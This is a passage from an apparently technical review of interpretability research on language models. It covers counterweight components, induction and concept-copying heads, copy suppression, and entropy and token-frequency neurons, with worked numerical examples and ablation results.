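E is the part's contribution, which is positive if it supports the correct answer. "Own" is what the part contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how much the contribution changes with the signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative γ a counterweight, because it opposes the core's signal in the intact model. A part with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

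The table gives an invented example in which contributions are added together. The core contributes 5λ, and a counterweight has an own term of −1 and a γ of −2.

| Dose λ | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Counterweight | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything else | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Margin | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

Removing the signal takes away the core's 5 units, but the margin falls by only 3 because the counterweight goes from −3 to −1. The counterweight changes by 1 at every step in the full row, so nothing switched on. A backup that switched on after damage would stay level until the signal fell below some threshold, and then rise. A researcher who saw only the columns for the intact and removed signal could report that the counterweight had repaired 2 of the 5 units.

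### How well the dose law held up

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of those were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

Some counterweights were large. One neuron in Gemma went from −2.1 in the intact model to +1.1 at full reversal, where it supplied 31% of the remaining margin on true statements and 22% on false ones. The Llama counterweight that the study features supplied under 2%, so this kind of opposition matters much more in some models than in others.

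Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at λ = +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ before measuring them. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in the new measurements across models, with a typical error of 9% of a direction's range. This accuracy required separate own terms for true and false statements. With a single own term for both, the predictions for Mistral were worse than a constant guess. The test was also fairly easy because the new doses lay between the old ones, and interpolating between neighbouring measurements gave better predictions than the fitted lines. The evidence supports a smooth, roughly proportional response, but it doesn't show that the response is exactly linear.

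Directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output vector tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. This fits the claim that the connection exists before any ablation. However, the alignment predicted a direction's effect in the intact model about equally well, and it does not indicate whether a slope is positive or negative.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked. Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30% is compatible with this, because reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting a head does.

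The law also held, with some exceptions, for name completion in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten later heads that the name movers could influence followed it, and all seven were counterweights, including several that Wang and colleagues had labelled backups. The slope was by far the steepest for a head already known for copy suppression, which lowers the score of tokens the model is about to repeat from the prompt.

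These counterweights existed before instruction tuning. Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the base versions of all four models, and the strongest counterweights responded to the core in those versions too. In Mistral, they restored about 24% of the lost margin in the base model and 8 to 11% in the tuned one. Post-training had enlarged the whole true/false signal roughly sevenfold, but the counterweights had grown by less.

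The study is limited to one task in these four models, with the answer read at a single token. It selected directions whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays describes that selection and not the whole network. The law holds only for activations in the natural range, because responses level off beyond full reversal. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that their results can't rule out a true backup, meaning a part that contributes nothing in the intact model and activates only after ablation.

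A counterweight opposes the core's signal, but it can still support the correct answer. One direction in a Mistral attention head has a fitted own term of 0.302 and a slope of −0.083, so it contributes about 0.22 in the intact model, 0.30 without the core's signal and 0.39 at full reversal. It helps throughout, and it helps more as the core fails, which is what most people would expect of a backup. The seven heads in GPT-2 small may therefore be both counterweights and backups in the ordinary sense, although the dose experiment is evidence against the idea that they stay idle until something breaks.

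### What a small ablation effect can mean

If removing a part of a model has little effect, that part may be unimportant, backed up by another part or opposed by one. McGrath and colleagues distinguish the last two cases with toy models in which the compensation is total, so removing the first part changes nothing. The table instead shows partial compensation, using invented numbers for two parts and their combined contribution to a margin.

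| | Unimportant | Backed up | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part's own contribution | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Later part's contribution, intact | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Later part's contribution, first part removed | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Loss from removing the first part | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss from removing the later part | 0 | 0 | −0.7 (a gain) |
| Loss from removing both | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

Removing the first part lowers the margin by 0.3 in every column, so that experiment alone can't show whether the part is unimportant, backed up or opposed. Removing it while holding the later part at its intact value would identify the unimportant part, because the margin would fall by 0.3 in that case and by 1 in the other two. Removing only the later part would distinguish those two, since the margin stays the same if the later part is an idle backup and rises if it was opposing the first.

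Opposition also complicates the test for redundancy that compares the joint loss with the sum of the single losses. In the last column, the single losses sum to −0.4 and the joint loss is 0.3. The joint loss exceeds the sum, as it would for redundant parts, even though neither part can replace the other. Researchers can rely on the sum only if they also check whether any single removal improved the score.

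Each of the three columns describes a mechanism with only one or two parts, so a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a behaviour is distributed. Researchers need to check the same alternatives when ablation fails in a much larger model, as it did in one study of deference at 70 billion parameters.

### The other half of the true/false signal

Ahmad and colleagues report that the core carries between 52.7% and 56.6% of the total effect on the true/false answer. That is a large share for one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models, out of several hundred thousand. However, the figure measures how much of the margin was lost when the researchers reversed the core's signal. Reversal counts the signal twice because it removes the signal and also adds its opposite. In the invented dose table, full reversal takes the margin from 6 to 0, a loss of 100%, although only 3 of the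 6 units depend on the core. If the real responses are also roughly linear, the core accounts for about 26 to 28% of the intact margin. This would explain why the average margin still favoured the correct answer in all four models with the core fully reversed.

About three quarters of the margin must then come from elsewhere. Counterweights can't account for it, because they only reduce the core's net effect. Part of it appears in the own terms, which show that later parts receive information about the statement by routes that bypass the core. The same signal also seems to have several sources. In the models with two core neurons, altering both moved the counterweights more than altering either one alone, and at low doses the effect was larger than the two separate effects combined.

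The rest could come from a dozen more strong neurons or from thousands of weak ones. Ahmad and colleagues didn't rank the remaining neurons and remove them in turn, so they have no concentration curve to distinguish the two cases. They also looked for the core only among parts with a recognisable vocabulary, so they would have missed a strong neuron without one. Even the core is local only in a limited sense. In Llama it is a neuron in layer 18 that reads a signal computed by earlier layers, so finding it doesn't show where the model recalls the fact or how many parts that recall requires.

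## Copying from the context

Copying makes up much of what a language model does. About 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular body of pretraining text, have already appeared earlier in the same stretch of roughly 4,000 tokens, according to *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026). Researchers also understand the mechanism of copying best. They have removed whole groups of attention heads and measured what was left, whereas for the true/false signal they had identified one or two strong neurons but had not counted the rest.

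### How an induction head works

The standard account of copying comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which builds on the team's earlier work with two-layer models. An induction head continues a pattern. If token A came just before token B earlier in the prompt, and A has now appeared again, the head raises the logit of B. It depends on a second head in an earlier layer.

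Suppose the prompt is "lamp river seven lamp" and the model has to predict the next token.

1. At "river", a previous-token head in an early layer puts its attention weight on the token just before. It writes a vector into the residual stream at "river" that marks "lamp" as the token before it.
2. At the second "lamp", the induction head compares the current token with what the stream holds at each position. The mark at "river" matches. If the comparison gives a score of 4 at "river" and 0 at the other three positions, "river" gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or 95%, of the attention weight.
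3. The induction head reads the token at that position and writes a vector that raises the logit of "river".

An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer to mark each token with the one before it, so a one-layer model can't have one. Induction works whatever the tokens are, which lets researchers test for it with random ones. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

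Olsson and colleagues also made the much larger claim that induction heads might account for most of a model's ability to use its prompt. To do this, the heads would have to match similar tokens as well as identical ones. Their evidence came from 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. Induction heads formed early in pretraining, just as the models became much better at using earlier text, and changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when the models improved. They rated this evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLP layers, but only medium and correlational for large ones. The narrower finding that models learn to copy during pretraining has held up well, which means that post-training starts from a model that can already copy.

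### Why there is more than one

An induction circuit needs only two heads, but trained models contain many heads that do the same job. Singh and colleagues trained a small two-layer model and could see this redundancy when they left only one head on at a time, but not when they removed one head at a time.

The task used images of handwritten characters instead of words. Each prompt gave two characters with a label for each, then repeated one of the characters, and the model had to supply its label. The labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising them. Singh and colleagues retrained the model from the same starting weights once for each of the eight second-layer heads, with only that head active in the layer throughout training. Every version eventually learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly than the full model.

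The extra heads therefore weren't necessary for the final ability, but they seem to have made it quicker to learn. A model might end up with several copying heads just because several were improving at once. This is a simpler explanation for redundant components than McGrath and colleagues' conjecture about accidental damage during training.

Singh and colleagues also found redundancy in the first layer, where each of three previous-token heads was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. Their accuracy figures can't establish their claim that the induction heads are additive, because the strongest head alone and the seven others together both score close to the ceiling. The model also had no MLPs, so the study is more useful as a warning about method than as a measurement of language models.

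### Thirty heads in GPT-2 small

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* provides such a measurement. Its prompts consist of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Nothing in the model's weights helps to predict random tokens, so any improvement on the second block has to come from copying:

copying gain = average loss on the first block − average loss on the second

The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the next token. In GPT-2 small, it falls from 12.61 on the first block to 0.21 on the second.

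The study divided the heads into groups from the weights alone, without looking at any copying. For each pair of heads in different layers, it calculated from the weights how well the directions that the earlier head writes line up with those that the later head reads:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the earlier head's output matrix, R is the matrix through which the later head reads, and the bars measure the overall size of a matrix. C is 0 if the later head can't read anything the earlier one writes. For a random orientation, C² averages 1 divided by the width of the stream, or 1/768 here. The study linked the pairs with unusually high values of C and used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting graph into groups. One group contained 30 of the model's 144 heads, including the five with the strongest induction behaviour. For each of those five, the strongest link of the kind step 2 needs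 came from the same previous-token head in layer 4.

The five induction heads were chosen for ablation because they had been identified by their behaviour, so the group's function was already known. The next table gives the share of the copying gain that disappeared when each head's activity was replaced with its average. The random sets had the same number of heads in each layer as the induction group.

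| Heads removed | Number | Gain lost | Median loss for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Main previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Other heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Group without the five induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Copying in GPT-2 small is localised in that about a fifth of the heads carry nearly all of it, and random sets of thirty heads carry almost none. It is clearly less localised than the list of recognised induction heads would suggest, because those five heads account for less than two thirds of the gain.

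The table also shows how the heads are arranged. Removing the previous-token head causes a loss of 1.9% and removing the 24 others causes one of 13.5%, but removing all 25 causes a loss of 72.9%, far more than the sum. This is expected if the heads are redundant, as the study also concludes. The 25 heads and the five induction heads show the opposite pattern. Their separate losses add up to 133.7%, but removing both groups causes a loss of only 94.7%, as expected of parts in series. Both results fit a two-stage chain in which several heads can do the work of the first stage.

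Some of the apparent redundancy may come from using the loss as the measure. As long as the correct token keeps most of the probability, its logit can fall a lot with little effect on the loss, so a first removal may look harmless and a second one disastrous. The 13.5% figure is also weak evidence by itself, since removing one of the random sets of 24 heads caused a 36.1% drop. The group also does more than copying. It includes two of the three name movers from the name-completion circuit, and removing all thirty heads raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51, compared with 0.09 for the five induction heads.

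### The same test in other models

The study repeated the experiment in five more models. In these models, each random set had the same number of heads as the group, but included only heads from outside it and wasn't matched by layer.

| Model | Heads in the group | Top five removed | Group without top five removed | Whole group removed | Random set removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
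| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

In GPT-2 medium, the cleanest replication, removing the five strongest induction heads reduces the gain by less than 5%, although the group that contains them accounts for over 90% of it. A researcher who ablated only the best-known heads in that model might well conclude that induction heads have little to do with copying.

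The other rows need more caution. A loss above 100% means the model now predicts the repeated block worse than the first one. The GPT-Neo result isn't evidence either way, because even removing 32 random heads destroys most of the model's copying. In GPT-2 large, the group holds a quarter of all heads, and removing it severely damages the model's handling of ordinary text. In Pythia-2.8B, the group holds 443 heads, or 43% of the total. Comparison with the random set shows that copying in this model does depend on heads in the group, but a group that large isn't local in a way that would help a developer. The groups contain all the heads that the strong links enclosed, so copying may need far fewer.

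### Neurons and directions

A few dozen heads carry the copying in GPT-2 small, but the contribution of neurons is spread over hundreds of them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* also ranked the model's neurons by how strongly they write into the five induction heads. Removing the top 100 reduced the copying gain by less than 1%. Removing the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, reduced it by 19.5%, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by about 0.1%.

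Copying looks extremely local when measured by the number of directions involved. In the study, deleting two of the 768 directions from the residual stream at every layer removed 92.3% of the gain in GPT-2 small. The same procedure removed between 82% and 96% of the gain in six models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%.

However, the study selected these two directions because they carry a lot of information about a token's position and little about which token it is. Induction needs positional information to track the order of tokens, but so do many other computations, so the directions are hardly specific to copying. Deleting them raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 in GPT-2 small, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token to about a fifth of its previous value, and by more than 8 in all three Pythia models.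 The result shows that copying relies on a small set of directions, and that much of the model's other work probably relies on them too.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The copying described so far repeats the same token. To translate a word from its prompt, a model also has to fetch something from an earlier position, but a head that moves one token at a time would struggle when the translation has a different number of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second set of heads that seem to copy whole words or names by their meaning. They call these concept induction heads, to distinguish them from token induction heads.

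To find the heads that copy whole words, the researchers wrote random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into several pieces, and then repeated the sequence up to the word's first piece. They made a second version of the prompt with different tokens in the first half, so there was nothing to copy. They then patched each head's output from the first prompt into the second, at the position just before the repeated word. If this raised the probability of the word's second piece, the head was probably carrying the whole word, because a token induction head at that position would promote only the first piece. To find the token induction heads, they used random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

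The token heads and concept heads overlapped little in the Llama models. When the next word was "windowpane", token heads attended mostly to its first piece and concept heads to its last, where models tend to gather the meaning of a word. Single heads had little effect on the probability of the second piece. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b raised it by only 0.0011, about ten times the effect of the next strongest. Concept copying therefore seems to depend on many heads, even though one has a much larger effect than the others.

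The main evidence for two routes comes from ablation. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and the start of a parallel list, which could contain translations, synonyms, antonyms or the same words again. The table shows how removing the highest-ranked heads of either kind affected Llama-2-7b.

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Little change |
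| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |

The last row shows redundancy between whole mechanisms. Either route can copy an English word, so removing one has little effect. Someone who tested only ordinary English might conclude that neither set of heads matters.

The models' output after ablation makes the division clearer. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a literary sentence instead of repeating it word for word, and kept most of the meaning. Llama-3-8b turned a short Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression. In another test, Feucht and colleagues patched the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt for a different word. Llama-2-7b then often gave the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese, so the heads had carried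 the word's meaning but not its language. Patching worked best with about 80 heads, roughly 8% of the model's total.

The separation is weaker in OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Removing concept heads from OLMo also damaged the copying of random tokens, and removing token heads from Pythia also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but they point out that this model saw 0.3 trillion training tokens, while the others saw at least 2 trillion, so its two routes may not have fully separated. Some of OLMo's concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, which fits that idea, though the pattern was less clear in Pythia. Even in Llama-2-7b, the two routes were harder to tell apart for single-token words.

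All four are base models, so both routes exist before post-training. A meaning-level route could also plausibly let a user's suggestion affect an answer when the user describes an option without naming it, though different heads might carry the user's opinion.

### A model with a dedicated copying part

Ordinary models have to build their copying mechanism out of attention heads. Godey and Artzi trained models with an extra output part that does the copying explicitly. At each step it spreads weights over the earlier positions in the prompt, then adds up the weights of all positions that hold the same token. This gives a probability for every token that has already appeared. The final prediction is a mixture:

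p = (1 − λ) × p(ordinary output) + λ × p(copying part)

The network computes a new value of λ, between 0 and 1, for each token. Godey and Artzi trained the whole system on plain next-token prediction and gave it no examples of when to copy.

They then used repeated random sequences to count induction heads in models with 1.7 billion parameters, including any head that put on average more than 0.3 of its attention on the correct earlier token. In sequences of 128 tokens, the models with the copying part had 4 such heads and the ordinary ones had 13 to 15. One of the 4 was usually much stronger than the rest. The models with the copying part also copied better. On sequences of 2,048 tokens, the version with full attention repeated the second half almost perfectly, while its ordinary counterpart did worse than a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary.

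This suggests that how widely copying spreads across heads depends on the architecture, and that copying itself doesn't require many heads. Singh and colleagues also found that one head can learn the task alone if necessary. Godey and Artzi argue that their design does better because the output layer loses most of the training signal on its way back into the network, and the copying part provides a second path. If they are right, ordinary models might develop many copying heads partly because each one receives a poor training signal.

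However, the head counts are weaker evidence than an ablation. They depend on attention scores, and GPT-2 small and medium still did much of their copying without their highest-scoring heads. The models with a copying part could also contain heads that score under 0.3 but still contribute. The study's largest models are also small by current standards.

### Copying against stored knowledge

Random tokens are useful for studying copying because the model has no stored answer for them. For the same reason, these experiments can't show what happens when a document contradicts something the model learned in pretraining. The heads that determine whether the model copies the document or gives the stored answer may not be the ones that repeat random tokens.

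The mixture in the previous section gives a simple picture of the conflict. Suppose a document states that Saturn has the shortest day and never mentions Jupiter. The ordinary output gives Jupiter 0.80 and Saturn 0.05, and the copying part gives Saturn 0.90. With λ = 0.5, Saturn gets 0.475 and Jupiter 0.40, so the model repeats the document. With λ = 0.4, Saturn gets 0.39 and Jupiter 0.48, so the model gives its stored answer. In this example λ determines the answer, and a developer could read or change it. The two parts still aren't fully separate, because the ordinary output also depends on attention heads that can copy.

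An ordinary model has no such number. Some heads add to the logit of Saturn, other components add to the logit of Jupiter, and the model favours the answer with the larger total. If a researcher removes the copying heads and the answer returns to Jupiter, this shows that those heads supplied "Saturn", but not that they determine which source the model follows. A better test would compare documents that contradict facts the model knows with documents about facts it doesn't know. A head that only copies should behave the same way in both cases, while a component that compares the document with stored knowledge should behave differently.

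Godey and Artzi tested a related ability with HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. They hid the documents from the main network, so only the copying part could reach them. With 500 irrelevant paragraphs added, the models still answered 34% to 38% of the questions exactly, compared with 14% for a model that never saw the documents. The copying part can therefore supply a good deal of information that the model couldn't produce from stored knowledge. But the test wasn't designed to make the documents contradict that knowledge, so it provides little evidence about which one the model would follow if they disagreed.

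### Copy suppression

Models also contain heads that work against copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one in GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10. In the paper's example, the prompt is "All's fair in love and". Earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because it has just appeared. In response, the suppression head attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes the correct continuation, "war", more likely.

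To find out how much of the head's activity this explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else it does. They kept its output only where it attended to tokens that the model was already predicting strongly, and only the part that lowered those same tokens. They then compared the effect on the model's predictions with that of removing the head's direct contribution entirely:

share explained = 1 − (change with only suppression kept / change with the head removed)

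The share was 76.9% over a large sample of ordinary web text. This is an unusually complete account of a single component, since it covers general text rather than one task. It doesn't explain why the head suppresses strongly in some cases and hardly at all in others. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker signs in the Pythia models, but they describe those in less detail.

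A suppression head counteracts the heads that copy, so when a researcher removes those heads, there is less copying to counteract and performance falls less than it otherwise would. In the name-completion task, the two main suppression heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair that followed the removal of the name movers. Backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, so their attention to it rises when the name movers are removed.

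The copying we observe is therefore a net result. Suppose copying heads add 6 to the logit of a repeated token and suppression heads subtract 2, for a net increase of 4. If further training halves the suppression, the net increase rises to 5 and the model copies more, even though the copying heads haven't changed. An increase in copying after post-training could therefore come from stronger copying heads or weaker suppression heads, and we could only tell which by comparing both sets of heads before and after training.

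Suppression also makes the model less confident. Most attention heads in GPT-2 small concentrate probability on fewer tokens, but this head spreads it out. Removing its direct effect changed the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident by McDougall and colleagues' measure.

That change is odd, because their other measurements show the head reducing overconfidence, so removing it should have made the model more overconfident. The finding that the head spreads probability out is easier to trust, because it follows directly from lowering the probability of a token the model was about to favour. McDougall and colleagues leave open whether such heads form because they improve calibration, or whether the improvement is a side effect of correcting naive copying. Either way, some of the same components affect both copying and token confidence. They include attention heads and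 some neurons that restrain copying as well as flattening the whole probability distribution.

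## Neurons that sharpen or flatten the next-word prediction

The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small makes the model less confident by lowering the logits of particular tokens. A few neurons in the last MLP layer can raise or lower confidence by moving all the logits further apart or closer together.

### Entropy as a measure of token confidence

Researchers usually measure how spread out a prediction is by its entropy:

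H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every token the model could choose. Suppose there are only four. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. If all four have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39, the highest possible value for four tokens. For the planet question, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.87. High token confidence means low entropy, whether or not the favoured token is correct.

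### How an entropy neuron works

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how some neurons can change the entropy of the next-word prediction while hardly affecting which token ranks first. Two earlier teams had noticed these neurons in GPT-2 because they have large output weights but seem to have little effect on the logits. Training penalises large weights, so weights that stay large are probably useful.

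The explanation involves the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, called the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2 small it almost ignores about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions. An entropy neuron writes nearly all its output into those directions, so it adds almost nothing to any logit, but it does make the stream larger. Normalisation then divides by this larger size, so everything else in the stream shrinks, and the logits shrink in proportion:

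logits with the neuron ≈ (S / S′) × logits without it

S is the size of the stream without the neuron's output, and S′ is the size with it. The gaps between logits shrink, which flattens the probabilities. The temperature setting in many chat programs does the same thing with one fixed number, whereas a neuron's activation varies from token to token.

For example, a stream might hold two numbers, (8, 6), with its length, 10, used as its size. The unembedding matrix ignores the second number and multiplies the first by 4 for token A and by 1 for token B. Normalisation divides the first number by 10 to give 0.8, so the logits are 3.2 and 0.8, and A has a probability of 92%. If an entropy neuron adds 9 to the second number, the stream becomes (8, 15), with a length of 17. The first number is now normalised to 8/17, or 0.47, and the logits are 1.88 and 0.47. A is still ahead, but its probability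 falls to 80% and the entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.49. A neuron that took the stream from (8, 15) back to (8, 6) would sharpen the prediction.

### Tests of the mechanism

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the ablation with the divisor fixed at its original value:

share through normalisation = 1 − (change with divisor fixed) / (total change)

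Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small. For entropy neurons, about 80% of the effect passed through the divisor in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2. In the Pythia and Gemma models only 30 to 40% did, so most of the effect must reach the output in some other way. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in training, possibly including dropout, are responsible. A version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had a more distinct set of ignored directions than one trained without it.

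If the explanation is right, entropy neurons should stop working in a model that has no variable divisor. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes such models, made by fine-tuning GPT-2 while replacing each divisor with a constant. In the original GPT-2 medium, ablating any of the top three entropy neurons raised the loss. In the version without normalisation, ablating them had no effect, although they still had the weights characteristic of entropy neurons.

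That version was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. This is like choosing among 13 equally likely tokens instead of 17. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.034, compared with about 0.019 in the original. (The paper prints the original model's figure as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues think the rise in overconfidence is too large for the disabled neurons to be the only cause. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the neurons somewhat, but only removing normalisation disabled them completely.

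*INTRYGUE* (2026) reports a simpler ablation on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. Ablating the top 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of the model's answers, while ablating 50 random neurons in the same layer barely changed it.

The 2024 finding is therefore well confirmed in GPT-2. The evidence is also good for Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, and more mixed for Pythia and Gemma. Researchers have since found neurons with similar weights in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, but these models are small by current standards. The much more demanding test of removing normalisation has been run only on GPT-2.

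### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that change each logit according to how common the token is. Word frequency is a sensible default when the context gives little information, since "the" is a better blind guess than "walrus". A token frequency neuron mainly does this:

change in logit = c × (log frequency of the token − average log frequency)

If "the" is 10,000 times as common as "walrus" and c is 0.1, the odds of "the" against "walrus" rise by a factor of 10,000 to the power 0.1, or about 2.5. A negative c shifts the odds toward rare tokens.

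Most of the evidence comes from Pythia-410M, whose training text is public, so the researchers could count its tokens. They ablated neurons in the last layer, then repeated each ablation while preventing any change in the logits along the frequency pattern. Preventing that change reduced the effect of five selected neurons. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B, about 60% of the effect of the most strongly frequency-dependent neurons came from changes along the same pattern.

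A token frequency neuron can lower confidence on some text and raise it on other text. On average, Pythia-410M predicts common tokens more often than they occur, and one such neuron brings the output closer to general token frequencies by suppressing them. On ordinary text, this made the model less confident in its correct predictions. On repeated text, the same neuron became more active, and preventing that increase raised the entropy, so the extra activity was sharpening the prediction.

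Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, identified what such neurons act on. They fitted a single direction that the unembedding matrix turns into approximate log frequencies. They found one in every model they examined, from 0.4 billion to 405 billion parameters. The amount of this direction in the final stream, λ, works as an exponent:

p(token) ∝ frequency^λ × evidence from the context

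In Llama-3.2-3B, λ fell as a coherent passage went on and jumped when the text switched to a different article. Raising λ moved predictions towards general word frequencies, and lowering it moved them away. Changes of the same size along random directions had little effect. The two factors aren't completely separate, because the rest of the stream can also favour common tokens.

Unlike rescaling, changing λ can change which token is most probable. In a maths problem about a boy who invites four friends to share cookies, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote "There are 4 friends", chose a comma over "invited", and then left the boy out of the count. Reducing λ by 35% made "invited" the most probable token, and the model reached the right answer. This is only an illustration, since only two of the nine models tested had a statistically significant gain in accuracy at their best setting.

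Liu and colleagues argue that token frequency neurons, like any other component, control the use of word frequencies only to the extent that they write along this direction. On this view, the mechanism is local in that it uses a single direction, even if many components write to it. They also call the direction distributed, in the older sense of being spread across many coordinates, because in the Llama and Pythia models its ten largest coordinates account for only 15 to 34% of its squared length.

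### How these neurons restrain copying

Models are usually very confident when they continue repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens of ordinary text followed by an exact copy, and stopped individual entropy neurons from rising above their average activation on the first block. Doing this to the most important neuron cut the entropy on the second block by up to 70%, and cut it by up to 20% on six-token repeats that occur naturally in web text. The neuron therefore normally makes the model less certain of the token it is copying. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right and prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. Preventing the change in two other entropy neurons slightly raised the entropy, so they were sharpening the prediction.

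Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested a stronger claim, that entropy neurons make models favour stored knowledge over the prompt. A typical prompt was "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could copy the prompt (Italy), use its stored knowledge (France) or give another answer. The researchers identified entropy neurons by their weights, selecting at most 2 in 1,000 neurons in the last layer, and set each one to its average activation. The table shows how often this changed the type of answer. The figures in brackets are averages for 100 random sets with the same number of neurons.

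| Model | Any change of type | Other answers that became copies | Stored answers that became copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying, and the third column supports this in four of the five models. But at most 1% of all answers changed type, which was still more than with 91 to 99% of the random sets. The evidence that the neurons protect stored knowledge is much weaker. Only Mistral-7B turned stored answers into copies clearly more often than with random neurons, and Phi-1.5 did so slightly more often.

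The mechanism predicts these low numbers, because the researchers always took the most probable token and a neuron that only rescales the logits can't change which token that is. Apart from small effects of constants that some models add after normalisation, any switch must come from the part of the neuron's output that reaches the logits directly. The experiment therefore can't show how much the neurons lower the probability of a copied token. It's also unclear whether the chosen neurons in Llama-3-8B are entropy neurons in the original sense, because their output weights are smaller than those of other neurons in the layer.

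The results also depended heavily on the replacement value. When Tighidet and colleagues set the chosen neurons in Llama-3-8B to three standard deviations above average, or to the highest value observed if that was lower, 99.5% of answers changed type. Forcing these neurons to extreme values together can therefore disrupt the output, but this is poor evidence of what they normally do.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

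Very few neurons help adjust confidence this way. In Llama-3-8B, Tighidet and colleagues selected about 10 of the 14,336 neurons in the last layer. But a single neuron can rescale the logits of every token in the vocabulary. Stolfo and colleagues studied only the last layer, to avoid interactions with later layers, so their results don't rule out similar neurons in earlier layers.

The entropy neurons may only apply an estimate of uncertainty that other parts of the model have computed. In GPT-2 small, the entropy neuron with the largest effect on repeated text had an average activation of about 9 on that text. Stolfo and colleagues made the strongest induction head attend only to the first token of the prompt, as many heads do when they have nothing to copy, and the neuron's activation fell to about 4. Instead replacing the head's output with its average over repeated text kept the activation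 at about 8. That average doesn't identify the next token, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating. Most of the entropy neurons probably receive this signal indirectly, through later MLP layers and another attention head.

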